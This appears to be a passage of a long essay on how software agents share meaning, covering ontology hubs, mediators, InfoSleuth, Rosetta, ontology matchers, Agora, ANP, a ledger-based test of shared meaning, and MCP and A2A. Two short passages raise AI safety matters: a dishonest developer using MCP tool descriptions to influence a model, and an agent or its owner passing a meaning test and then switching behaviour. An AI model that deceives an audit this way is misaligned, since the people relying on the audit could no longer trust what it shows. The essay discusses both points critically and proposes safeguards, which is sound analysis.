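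The levels are also only as reliable as the people who declare them. In another of FIPA's scenarios, a designer makes a complete French translation of an American ontology of cars, declares the two equivalent and gives the mapping to an ontology agent in France. This label is wrong by FIPA's definition, because equivalent ontologies share a vocabulary and these two use different words. They are strongly translatable in both directions. The mistake is harmless here, but since FIPA confused two of the levels in its own standard, users of the standard probably would too.

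### A grapefruit lost at the hub

Suppose that the simpler English ontology is the hub and has terms only for fruit, lemons, oranges and apples. A supermarket's agent and a grower's agent both use French, but different companies built them and their terms for prices, grades and delivery do not match, so they communicate through the hub. Both agents have separate terms for grapefruit (*pamplemousse*) and pear (*poire*).

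The supermarket's agent orders 200 kg of *pamplemousse*, and the translator into the hub has no suitable term for it. The translator can report this, which stops the order. It can choose the nearest specific term, perhaps "orange", which changes the order. Or it can use the broader class and order 200 kg of fruit, in which case the grower's agent might send pears.

Improving the translator out of the hub would not help. Let f stand for translation into the hub and g for translation out of it. If f replaces both words with the broader class, then

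f(pamplemousse) = f(poire) = fruit, and so g(f(pamplemousse)) = g(f(poire))

However g translates "fruit", it produces the same French word for both, and that word must be wrong for at least one of them. Two agents that could have understood each other on this point now cannot, because the hub lacks a distinction they both make.

The grower's agent may get no warning of this loss. Every term in the hub has a French counterpart, so the hub's ontology is strongly translatable into French, and an agent that checks only this step will conclude that nothing was lost. To discover the loss, it would also have to check the step into the hub, or ask how the two French ontologies relate to each other. The level of translatability describes whole ontologies rather than individual messages; an order for lemons, for example, would pass through the same hub without loss.

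The obvious remedy is to add grapefruit to the hub, which takes one request if the ontology agent accepts it. Coriander is harder to fix because a hub that serves both kinds of cook needs separate terms for the leaf and the seed, and somebody has to revise both cuisines' translators to use them. Each new community still adds only two translators, but the hub has to include more of the distinctions that communities make, so its maintainers need to understand more subjects.

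### Wiederhold's mediators

One response is to have many hubs, each run by specialists. Wiederhold (1992), in *Mediators in the architecture of future information systems*, proposed software modules, which he called mediators, to sit between databases and the applications on people's workstations. A single database may hold too much data, in too much detail, for an ordinary user. Using several databases together is also difficult because they represent and structure the same information differently.

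*The roles of artificial intelligence in information systems* arranges the design in three layers. The bottom layer holds the data sources, which run on servers. The middle layer holds many mediators, each managed by specialists in its subject. The top layer consists of decision makers, who work independently at their own workstations. Wiederhold and Genesereth (1997), in *The conceptual basis for mediation services*, add that the users of the data sources typically develop and maintain them autonomously, so the mediators have to adapt to the sources.

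A mediator that specializes in fruit would be unlikely to leave out grapefruit, so this arrangement is more promising than one hub for everything. But an application may need several mediators, and where their subjects overlap, their terms may conflict. A supermarket might use one mediator for nutrition and another for customs duties, and the two might classify tomatoes differently. Dividing the hub makes each part easier to maintain, but it brings back some of the pairwise translation the hub was supposed to eliminate.

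Wiederhold's mediators also do more than translate. If a mediator condenses a large volume of data for a decision maker, it affects which facts that person sees as well as the words that describe them.

### InfoSleuth and the many names of mercury

InfoSleuth, which the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) developed in Texas in the 1990s, is a more concrete example. Its pilot project, the Environmental Data Exchange Network (EDEN), dealt with hazardous waste clean-up. *Agent-Based Semantic Interoperability in InfoSleuth* (Fowler, Nodine and colleagues, 1999) lists nine data sources from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the European Environment Agency. These sources included profiles of contaminated Army and Air Force sites, toxicology data and records of hazardous waste shipments, stored in three different database products.

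The developers wrote a common ontology of contaminated sites, the wastes that contaminate them and the technologies for cleaning them up, without basing it on the structure of any particular database. Each database had a "resource agent" that translated between the ontology and the database's own tables. To add a database, developers wrote a resource agent for it and advertised what the database held, without having to change the other databases.

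Suppose a user asks which sites are contaminated with quicksilver. The user's agent converts the word into the ontology's standard term, "Mercury", with help from a "value mapping agent". A matchmaker identifies the databases that are likely to have relevant records, and another agent divides the question among those databases' resource agents. One database might list mercury under its number in a standard chemical registry, 7439-97-6, and another under the same number without the dashes. Each resource agent converts "Mercury" into whatever its database uses. The agents then convert the names in the results back into the standard term, and then into the user's preferred one.

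The hub works well here because all four expressions refer to the same substance. Abbreviations and misspellings, such as "sulph. acid" for sulfuric acid, are harder to handle because people keep introducing new ones, and somebody has to keep the list of equivalents up to date. MCC put such conversions in separate agents so that several applications could use them and developers could update them without changing the common ontology.

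The databases also differed in how much detail they gave. One might list individual chemicals and another only groups of hazardous waste. The EDEN ontology therefore made both "chemical" and "waste" subclasses of "substance", so a user could ask about substances in general, or only about chemicals when the difference mattered. A broader term would have helped the supermarket only if it were willing to accept any fruit.

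The developers made the ontology abstract so that future databases could map to it too. As a result, Fowler and colleagues acknowledge, "exact mapping will be relatively rare". For contamination levels, for example, some databases gave the concentration of a chemical along with the depth, location, date and method of sampling. Others had one measurement for an entire site, or recorded only that the chemical was present.

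Fowler and colleagues suggest that a translator could handle the last case by inferring that the chemical had reached a level at which federal law requires action. That may often be a reasonable inference, but unlike the translation that lost the grapefruit, it would add information that was not in the database. A user who saw it next to real measurements could easily mistake it for one. This is presumably one reason EDEN labelled every result with its source. MCC was also developing annotations that would let users trace a figure back to the raw data, change how the system had converted it, and run the query again.

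Pitts and Fowler show results from a demonstration that drew on three of the databases, so the design could answer at least some questions across them. But Fowler and colleagues say much work remained before officials or the public could use the system, and they do not measure how often its translated answers were correct. The later paper *Scalable Semantic Brokering over Dynamic Heterogeneous Data Sources in InfoSleuth* (Nodine, Ngu and colleagues, 2001) describes a design that spreads the matchmaking over several brokers, so the system is less centralized than the word "hub" suggests. The common ontology stayed at the centre and somebody had to write it in advance, but the benefit was that the owners of nine databases did not have to adopt it.

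### Rosetta and the missile sites

Rosetta was an attempt to translate the requests and replies of agents that make plans, whereas databases mostly exchange facts. The research group IKCAP's project page, *Ontology-Based Agent Communication*, describes it as a DARPA-funded prototype and presents it as a service that developers could add to an existing system of agents. According to Shuldiner's *Rosetta*, agents first register their ontologies with the server, which then sets up communication between a particular pair.

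According to *Ontology-Based Translation*, a slide about the project, the server combined two kinds of ontology, one covering plans in general and the other a broad range of subjects. It also had tools for rewriting messages, which the developers adapted from OntoMorph, ontology-merging software that applies rewrite rules to formal expressions.

*Using Rosetta with CoABS TIE 1*, another slide, describes a military experiment in which agents planned helicopter routes. These agents worked with route segments, so they needed to request the surface-to-air missile sites between two named points. The agent that could find missile sites accepted only database queries about regions. The developers had to write wrappers that converted each segment into an area and then generated a query, such as one for sites between latitudes 29.355 and 29.3843 and longitudes 48.011 and 48.0399. Rosetta was supposed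 to take over this kind of conversion so that each helicopter agent would not need its own wrapper.

A dictionary of equivalent terms would not be enough for this, because a route segment and a rectangle are different things. The rectangle in the example is only about 3 km on each side. A missile site just outside it could still threaten a helicopter inside, so whoever writes the conversion has to decide how far from the route to look. A helicopter agent that received the answer "no sites" could not determine whether the route was safe or the rectangle was too small, unless the translator also reported the area it had searched.

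The slide that lists Rosetta's components also claims that translation takes less work and is more accurate with a unifying ontology, and that each new agent needs little extra work. The saving in work is plausible given the count of translators, but the gain in accuracy is much less certain. It depends on whether the ontology contains the distinctions the agents need, and the slide gives no measurements.

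Rosetta's developers could study the agents they wanted to connect, but Burstein and McDermott (2005) asked whether translation by mediators would still work in an open system. A central service can translate between two ontologies only if someone has given it both, along with the mappings between them, or if it can derive the mappings itself. When two agents meet for the first time, they may be the only ones with information about which terms they need to match.

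## The case for meanings settled between the agents themselves

Those two agents can at least compare their terms with each other. Supporters of this position want agents to look for common ground when they need it, or test whether they already have it, without a permanent translator between them. This avoids preparing mappings that might go unused. Two companies' ontologies might each contain thousands of terms, but an order for grapefruit involves only a few, and most pairs of companies never trade.

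The idea predates agents built on language models. Pazienza, Sguera and Stellato (2007) proposed adding linguistic resources to FIPA's ontology service so that agents could cooperate without first agreeing on what their symbols meant. They recognized that such an agent must weigh how much it can learn from an unfamiliar partner against how far it can trust what it learns.

### How software finds a mapping

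An agent that meets an unfamiliar ontology needs mappings between that ontology and its own. Programs called ontology matchers propose these mappings. *Ontology Agents in FIPA-compliant Platforms*, by Briola, Locoro and Mascardi, describes a mapping as a record with an identifier, two terms, the relation between them and a confidence, usually from 0 to 1. The terms may be equivalent, one may be broader than the other, or they may overlap or exclude each other. In one example, a matcher lists "TechnicalReport" in one ontology as equivalent to "Techreport" in another with a confidence of 1.0. The confidence is the matcher's own similarity score, so even the maximum does not prove that the terms mean the same thing.

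The simplest matchers compare spelling, for example by finding the longest run of characters that two names share or counting the short sequences that occur in both. This works for "Techreport" but fails for "car" and "auto". Language-based methods can match that pair by looking the words up in a resource such as WordNet, which groups English words by meaning. Neither method helps much with "coriander" in Chinese and European cooking, where the word is the same but the concepts differ.

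A matcher can use structure to judge whether two terms are equivalent. One ontology places coriander under parsley and the other under pepper, which suggests that the terms are not equivalent. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists two further clues, the individual items that belong to each class and the axioms from which software can draw inferences. For example, if two suppliers' databases file the same products under "citrus" and "agrumes", the classes probably correspond.

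Briola and colleagues built an ontology agent that runs three spelling comparisons and a WordNet comparison in parallel. It keeps every mapping that any of the four methods proposes with a confidence of at least 0.5. They knew of no earlier FIPA-style ontology agent that offered matching. Their agent can also match both ontologies to a third, very general one and then join the results by multiplying the confidences. If "car" matches "vehicle" at 0.8 and "auto" matches "vehicle" at 0.9, the agent links "car" to "auto" at 0.72. The third ontology is again a hub and has a hub's weakness, since "lorry" might match "vehicle" just as well and the agent could then link "car" to "lorry".

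To score a matcher, evaluators compare its output with a reference list of correct mappings, which people have usually compiled or checked by hand. Precision is the share of the proposed mappings that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct mappings that the matcher found. The F-measure combines them:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one test by Briola and colleagues, the matcher proposed 72 mappings, of which 7 were correct, a precision of 0.097. An agent that acted on those mappings would have been wrong about nine times in ten. Recall was 0.084, which implies a reference list of 83 mappings, and the F-measure was 0.09.

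### How good the matchers are

Matchers have improved a great deal, at least on some subjects. The main public test is the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), where "alignment" means a set of mappings. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) contains the latest full results, which cover 20 systems and 12 groups of tests. In one long-running test, matchers must connect 2,744 classes from an ontology of mouse anatomy with 3,304 from one of human anatomy.

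| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Recall without identical names | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.820 | 47 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.698 | not given |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.588 | 500 |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.602 | 8 |
| Looking for identical names | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0 | not given |

Agent-OM and LogMapLLM both use general-purpose language models. Agent-OM uses them to retrieve candidate terms and to judge the matches. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes two entries, one using commercial models and a cheaper one using open models. LogMapLLM relies on the older LogMap program for most of the work and uses a language model only to check mappings that LogMap rates as uncertain. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) explains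 this approach. On the anatomy task, adding the language model raised LogMap's precision from 0.917 to 0.964 and barely changed its recall, but took about 60 times as long.

Anatomy ontologies are fairly easy to match, since a program that only looks for identical names finds 62% of the mappings. Ontologies about organizing academic conferences are much harder. A matcher called ALIN had the best F-measure on those, 0.65, compared with 0.61 for Agent-OM and 0.56 for a simple spelling comparison. ALIN's precision was 0.62, so more than a third of its mappings were wrong. When the conference ontologies were also in different languages, the best F-measure fell to 0.44.

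Some correspondences involve more than a pair of terms. For example, "accepted paper" in one conference ontology may correspond to "a paper whose decision is an acceptance" in another. Matcha was the only entrant in the conference test that evaluators marked by hand, and it got none of these mappings right. Rosetta's route segments and map rectangles pose a similar problem, so automatic matching would probably not have replaced the hand-written conversions there.

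Language models do not make a matcher reliable across subjects. LogMapLLM had the best F-measure in two of five biomedical tests without training examples. In one of those two, which used terms for tumours, it scored 0.782 and Agent-OM scored 0.211. These scores may also overstate how well the systems work, because many tests have public answers and developers may tune their systems on them. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 experiment in which Macilenti and colleagues applied a prompting method from the OAEI tests to a larger, unpublished set. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on pairs in which one term was broader than the other.

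A simple rule can matter more than a clever measure of similarity. *Open Ontologies* (2026) describes a matcher whose F-measure on anatomy ontologies rose from 0.182 to 0.832 when it allowed each term only one partner. Changing how it weighted its clues moved the score by less than 0.004. The rule suits two anatomies with roughly the same parts, but if one shop's "citrus" covered another's "lemons" and "oranges", it would let "citrus" match only one of them. The same matcher scored only 0.438 on conference ontologies.

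Two agents that meet have an advantage over a matcher working alone because they can ask each other questions. The OAEI tests something close to this by letting matchers question a simulated user. On the conference ontologies, about 187 requests to a user who was always right raised ALIN's F-measure from 0.665 to 0.79. When the user answered wrongly 20% of the time, the score was 0.635, lower than without asking. So asking helps only if the partner's answers are good, and a partner that misunderstands the question may make the matching worse.

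### Agents that write their own protocols

Agents built on language models can also work out a new format together in ordinary language. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) designed Agora for this purpose and describe it in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. They argue that no single way of communicating is flexible, cheap to run and easy for developers to support all at once. Natural language is flexible, but every message requires an expensive call to a model. Ontologies can express almost anything, but developers have to program each agent to handle the ones its network uses. Agora's agents therefore use standard formats for common requests and natural language for rare ones. For requests in between, they negotiate a protocol and write the code for it themselves.

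They record the result in a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and what they mean. A hash, a short code computed from the text, identifies the document. Each message contains the hash, the request and at least one address where the receiver can download the document. The receiver recomputes the hash to check that it has the right text. No central authority has to assign names, and nobody can alter a definition unnoticed, since any change to the text would produce a different hash.

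In one demonstration, an agent named Alice managed bookings for guided tours of London and needed weather forecasts from Bob, an agent running on a different company's model. At first Alice asked for each forecast in English, and Bob's model interpreted the question, consulted a database and wrote a reply. As the costs added up, the two agents negotiated a protocol. Alice would send a location and a date, and Bob would return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four words: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Each agent then wrote a routine to handle its side, so neither had to call a language model for later forecasts.

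Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, while an average exchange in English cost $0.020. If running the routines costs almost nothing, the agents save money from the third forecast onwards. If a routine fails, they can go back to English, and if Bob goes offline, Alice can offer the same document to another weather agent.

Marro and colleagues then tested a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent requests to 15 agents that offered services such as hotel bookings and taxis. A thousand requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 in natural language alone. Agents shared their protocols through three databases and gradually settled on the same ones for the same tasks. A restaurant's agent could ask a delivery agent for a driver, and the delivery agent could check the traffic with a third, though no agent had information about the whole chain. The agents could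 often reuse protocols because they sent many requests to few services, so a network with more varied requests would presumably save less.

This is good evidence that agents can agree on a format cheaply, but weaker evidence that they agree on meaning. A matching hash shows that Alice and Bob have the same text, but they may still read it differently. For example, the weather fields specify Celsius but not whether "temperature" means the day's high or its average. The cost comparison would not reveal such a misunderstanding, because a cheaper exchange counts as a saving even if the agent answers the wrong question.

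The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, adds a test of the agreed protocol. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) call its negotiating layer a "meta-protocol", meaning a protocol for choosing protocols. Agent A describes in natural language what it needs, what it will send and what it expects back, and suggests candidate protocols. Agent B can accept, refuse or make a counter-proposal, and the agents continue until they agree or give up. If they agree, each generates code for the chosen protocol. Before using it, they agree on test data and debug the code together. If their needs change, they negotiate again.

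Joint testing could catch the temperature problem if the test data included a day when the high and the average differed and the agents compared the answers with what they meant. It would miss any difference in meaning that the test data did not reveal. Chang and colleagues also concede that the procedure is slow and that repeating it for every conversation would take enormous resources. They want agents to save and share their agreements, but have not worked out how to reward agents for doing so or how a community should choose among competing protocols.

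ANP's agents also start with some shared terms. They describe themselves using schema.org, a public vocabulary for web pages, and ANP's own definitions of words such as "agent", "service" and "interface". As with FIPA's meta-ontology, agents need a few common terms before they can negotiate the rest. ANP has attracted some interest from industry. Contributors from China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom and Huawei joined its developers in writing *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expired in April 2026.

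The LMOS protocol, from the open-source Eclipse LMOS project, has a similar negotiating layer, but agents use it to choose a transport. According to Eclipse's *Introduction*, they can switch between web standards such as HTTP and WebSocket without changes to the application. That does nothing to settle what a message means. In one of the project's own scenarios, a manufacturer's quality-control agent asks a supplier's agent about defects in natural language, so the two would still have to work out what counts as a defect. (Fleming and colleagues propose a separate network layer for negotiating meaning.)

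### Testing whether two agents mean the same thing

Agents can agree on a definition and still apply it differently. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, give the example of one agent telling another to "flag high-risk cases". If the first means any case that raises a concern and the second flags only severe ones, both will believe they are enforcing the same policy. They propose ignoring definitions and comparing the agents' behaviour. This approach draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who described a term's meaning through the situations in which a speaker would accept or reject it.

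Two agents judge the same series of events, such as posts that a website might remove. For each event and term, each agent answers yes, no or neutral. Each answer goes into a public ledger with the agent's identity, the term and a public identifier for the event, so that outsiders can check the result. Both agents give a definite answer, yes or no, on k events. They contradict each other on c of these, with one answering yes and the other no.

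The observed rate of contradiction, c/k, could be low by luck. The protocol therefore uses the Wilson upper bound, a statistical estimate of how high the true rate could plausibly be:

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here p is c/k, and z depends on how confident the agents' owners want to be. At 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and z² is 2.706. The protocol certifies a term if u is no higher than a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers together often enough. The agents use only certified terms for important decisions, but they may use the others for exploration and low-stakes messages.

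If the agents never contradict each other, p is zero and the formula becomes much simpler:

u = z² / (k + z²) = 2.706 / (k + 2.706)

At a threshold of 5%, a term needs 52 comparisons if there are no contradictions and 87 if there is one. At a threshold of 2%, which Schoenegger and colleagues suggest as the strict end of the range for safety-critical uses, a term needs 133 comparisons even if the agents agree every time.

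They state that a certified term's true rate of contradiction is below the threshold with at least the chosen confidence. That is slightly too strong, because Wilson's formula is an approximation. If two agents contradict each other on just over 5% of events, they still have about a 6.9% chance (0.95⁵²) of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction, which is above the promised maximum of 5%. An exact calculation requires 59 comparisons. The correction is easy and does not affect the basic idea.

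Schoenegger and colleagues first tested the protocol on simulated agents that applied six colour terms to events. They used a threshold of 5% and added some random errors to the answers.

| Agents' rules for using the terms | Disagreement with all terms | Disagreement with certified terms | Average number certified, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
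| Random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The middle row is the most encouraging, because the protocol removed most of the excess disagreement and left the agents with almost half their vocabulary. The more striking fall, from 40.7% to 1.8%, is less useful because in 95 of the 100 runs the protocol certified no terms. This was the correct result, since the agents had no common meanings, but it left them unable to communicate. The 1.8% presumably describes the other five runs. An average of 0.2 terms over 100 runs means roughly four terms in each of those five, so their random rules probably happened to be similar.

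In the first row, even agents with identical rules lost more than a third of their terms, because random errors produced some contradictions. A term with a true contradiction rate of 2% has only about a 35% chance of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction. More comparisons would save more of these terms, but the test would take more work.

The second test used two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on 150 examples to moderate content in a different way. After both had judged the audit events, two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", survived at a threshold of 6%. The agents lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", the words they would need to report a problem. Disagreement on new events fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with the remaining two. The 2.6% represents at most two contradictions, because two terms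 and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons.

Certified terms may drift in meaning if an owner updates a model or the agents start to see different kinds of events. In a simulation of such drift, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6% when the agents kept using the old list. Retesting removed the term that had drifted and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but it also shrank the average list from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiating meanings brought the average back up to 4.0. Under the proposed rule for renegotiation, the agent that has given more definite answers about a term keeps its meaning, and the other adopts that meaning before they test the term again. Schoenegger and colleagues call this only a sketch. The rule could let an agent define a term simply because it gives definite answers about everything.

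The protocol's treatment of neutral answers is also a problem, because a yes from one agent and a neutral answer from the other do not count as a contradiction. The simulations required both agents to give definite answers on only 10% of the events where at least one did. A term could therefore pass if the agents agreed on 52 events and, on another 468, one flagged the content while the other had no opinion. For two moderators, that would be a serious difference in what "harmful" means.

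The guarantee covers two agents and one term at a time. Ten agents would not need to repeat the whole test for every pair, because each could judge the same events once and software could compare all 45 pairs from the ledger. But agreement between some pairs does not ensure the same level of agreement between others. If A and B contradict each other on 5% of a set of events, and B and C on another 5%, A and C could differ on 10%, even if all three always give definite answers. A vocabulary that works for all ten agents may be very small.

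Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on the compound "high-risk". Even without compounds, errors add up when a decision depends on several terms. If each of ten terms has an independent 5% chance of a contradiction, the chance of at least one is about 40%. "Sensitive" may also mean different things in medicine and politics, so the test events have to cover the settings in which the agents will use the word.

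The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly, but a dishonest agent could pretend to agree during the test and apply a different meaning later. Schoenegger and colleagues think this is probably beyond current systems, because an agent would have to recognize the test, keep up the pretence and switch afterwards. This seems much too optimistic for agents with different owners. An owner could arrange the deception without the agent planning anything, for instance by entering one model for the test and using another afterwards. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest future safeguards that would make this harder, such as testing at random times and keeping some events secret.

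Finally, somebody has to run the ledger and prevent anyone from altering old entries. One company can appoint an administrator for its own agents, but agents from several companies need a consortium or a decentralized system, and their owners have to agree on how to govern it. The ledger's operator never handles the agents' messages, so it cannot turn an order for grapefruit into one for oranges. But whoever chooses the test events could leave out the ones on which a favoured agent would fail.

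## The case for natural language without a shared ontology

Agents would not need negotiated protocols or ledgers of test answers if they could understand each other in ordinary English. Supporters of the fourth position think language models have largely made this possible. A model learns how people use words by training on an enormous amount of text, so two agents built on such models start with a large shared vocabulary that neither developer had to write.

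The benefit is clearest with synonyms. The developers of EDEN, the hazardous waste project, needed a separate agent and a list of equivalents to convert "quicksilver" into "Mercury". A current language model recognizes "quicksilver" without a list, and probably "sulph. acid" too. It can also handle terms nobody foresaw, as long as someone explains them. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can pick up a new tool from a description in its prompt, the text its model reads before responding. An agent with a fixed ontology would have to wait for its developers to add the new terms.

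If a request is still unclear, the agent can ask about it in the same language. A supplier's agent that receives an order for coriander can ask whether the cook wants leaves or seeds, even if no ontology separates the two.

Using natural language also doesn't require anyone to convene a committee. Many developers whose agents meet today have never been in contact, unlike the PACT teams. Yuan and colleagues report that earlier agent standards struggled to spread partly because ontologies were expensive to maintain and didn't fit well with ordinary web software. English works rather like a hub vocabulary that is already in place. Language models can translate into and out of it, and it has words for nearly everything that people trade, unlike the hub in the grapefruit example. Where English lacks a word, the sender can use a phrase.

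### What MCP and A2A standardize

The two best-known standards for agents built on language models, MCP and A2A, leave most of the meaning to natural language. MCP connects an agent to tools and data. It defines how the agent's software asks a server which tools it offers, how it calls one, and how the server returns a result or an error. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), includes a sample tool with these main parts:

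| Part of the definition | What the sample contains |
|---|---|
| Name | get_weather |
| Description of the tool | "Get current weather information for a location" |
| Input rules ("inputSchema") | One field, "location", which must hold text |
| Description of that field | A city's name or a zip code |

Ordinary software can check a call against the "inputSchema" part. It requires the location to be text, so a bare number would fail, but "banana" would pass. The rest depends on reading. The official Model Context Protocol documentation defines the description simply as a human-readable account of what the tool does. (Because the model reads this text, a dishonest developer can also use it to influence the model.)

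Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella to Leeds. Nothing in the tool's definition links umbrellas to weather, but a language model can make the connection and call the tool with "Leeds". The definition does not specify whether "current" means this minute or today, or which unit the temperature will be in. The model can read the unit if the server returns "72°F", but has to guess if it returns "22". *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates MCP's support for structured output to June 2025. A developer could therefore add a field for the unit, but the protocol does not require one.

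A2A connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card", which lists what it can do and how to contact it. The Agentic AI Foundation gives developers a deliberately trivial sample, of which these are the main parts:

| Part of the card | What the sample contains |
|---|---|
| Agent's name | "Sample Agent" |
| Agent's purpose | Testing whether streamed replies work |
| Description of its one skill | "Say hi." |
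| Tag for the skill | "sample" |
| Example of a message to send | "hi" |
| Formats | Accepts text; returns text or the status of a task |

Even "Say hi." could mean either that the agent greets the user or that it expects a greeting. The example message, "hi", suggests that the user goes first, and a language model would probably infer this. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for the format, defines an agent's name as human-readable text and gives "Recipe Agent" as an example. The tags are free text too, so another developer might write "greeting" where this one wrote "sample".

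A2A is much more precise about how agents manage a job. Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that one agent sends a message containing text, files or structured data, and the other either answers at once or opens a task. The task is in one of eight states, such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". The "input required" state pauses the task until the first agent supplies more information, which gives the second agent a standard way to ask which Springfield the first one means. The first agent sees only what the second chooses to return, not its reasoning, memory or tools, so it has to judge from the replies whether the second has understood.

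The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits A2A with "a common semantic model". That description fits words such as "task" and "completed", which the standard defines, but not terms specific to a trade, such as "delivered", whose meaning it leaves to the agents.

### Adoption by late 2026

MCP is by far the more widely used of the two. Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who help lead the project, count more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly.

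Counts of actual calls are more informative. Anthropic's Claude made over 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP-compatible tools in early 2026, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on a talk by Soria Parra. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' agents made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. That is rapid growth, but the multiple doesn't show how small the starting number was.

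The evidence for A2A is weaker. The Linux Foundation, which hosts the project, counted more than 150 supporting organizations in April 2026, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) repeated that number in August. But Search Engine Journal gives the same number for July 2025, so the published count had not visibly grown in a year. "Supporting" a standard may also mean little more than endorsing it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, but Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, the consultancy Emerton Data reports using MCP heavily and A2A very little so far.

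Several other standards were available too. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, surveyed them in October and quoted an analyst who called the situation a "land grab". The main ones were:

| Standard | Main purpose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools and data | Current specification dated 28 July 2026 |
| A2A | Passing tasks between agents | Version 1.0.1 stable, 1.1 nearly ready |
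| Agentic Resource Discovery | Finding tools and services | Launched in summer 2026 |
| AGNTCY | Finding and identifying agents | Linux Foundation project, begun at Cisco |
| ANP | Connecting agents across open networks | Open-source project |

Agent protocols would benefit from a shared vocabulary for their names, because "ACP" alone can refer to at least five protocols, three from Branscombe's list and two more from the survey by Yuan and colleagues.

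These figures show that developers find standards useful even when they lack a subject ontology. They are weaker evidence that agents understand each other in natural language, because most of the traffic is MCP. In a typical MCP call, a model reads a developer's description and then calls an ordinary program, so only the model has to interpret English.

### Where the work of agreeing on meaning goes

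In their April 2026 survey, Yuan and colleagues judged that 13 of the 18 protocols explicitly supported transport and about two-thirds explicitly supported schemas. Eight explicitly supported keeping a shared context, but only about a quarter supported verifying an interpretation. Only A2A, Agora and PXP (a protocol for exchanges between a person and a language model) supported clarifying a request.

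The PXP protocol uses natural language and still tests for understanding. Every message contains a prediction, an explanation in ordinary words and one of five tags, such as "ratify", "refute" or "revise". The receiver compares both the prediction and the explanation with its own, and the result determines which tag it sends back. Two parties can therefore discover that they reached the same answer for incompatible reasons.

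Yuan and colleagues credit A2A with support for clarification but also complain, somewhat inconsistently, that it does not specify how agents should negotiate an ambiguous meaning. Both points are defensible. A2A's "input required" state lets an agent ask a question, but the model must first detect the ambiguity, and a model that confidently picks the wrong Springfield will not ask.

Their judgement that MCP has no support for clarification seems a little harsh. Since June 2025 the protocol has included "elicitation", which lets a server request more information during a job, although the Model Context Protocol documentation describes this as input from the user, not from the calling agent. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports that Anthropic added the feature to Claude in November 2026. MCP's developers have mostly concentrated on other problems.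 McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes the July 2026 revision as the largest since the launch. It made servers easier to scale, tightened authorization and improved handling of long jobs, but none of the changes she lists helps agents agree on what a term means.

That work stays in developers' prompts and wrapper code, where, as Yuan and colleagues describe, the burden can build up unnoticed. Suppose a company changes its customer numbers from integers to text. The messages still arrive, and a language model may reinterpret an odd value from context instead of reporting an error. The fault appears later as a wrong answer or a refusal, and developers struggle to trace it. A model may also mistake a proposal for a statement of fact and act on an agreement that nobody made. Two banks' agents may each reason correctly about "non-performing loans" but use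 different definitions. Yuan and colleagues give no figures for this burden, so their survey cannot show whether it exceeds the burden of maintaining an ontology.

I think the case for natural language is weakest for private facts. People don't have to define "quicksilver" for a language model, but they still have to define the names and rules that their own organization invented. A model cannot learn from general training that TT-4201 and ReflowZone4 lead to the same transmitter, because only the factory's engineers have that information. One of them has to write it down. If that engineer puts it in a prompt, the result is a small, informal ontology that other companies' agents cannot see and ordinary software cannot easily check.

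Many systems mix the two approaches. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols, and all the agent-to-agent protocols among them can carry both free text and structured data. Microsoft's NLWeb project lets an agent question a website in natural language but returns the answers in the schema.org vocabulary, according to Search Engine Journal. The agent can ask for family-friendly restaurants in its own words and receive results with standard labels.

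### Does natural language lose information?

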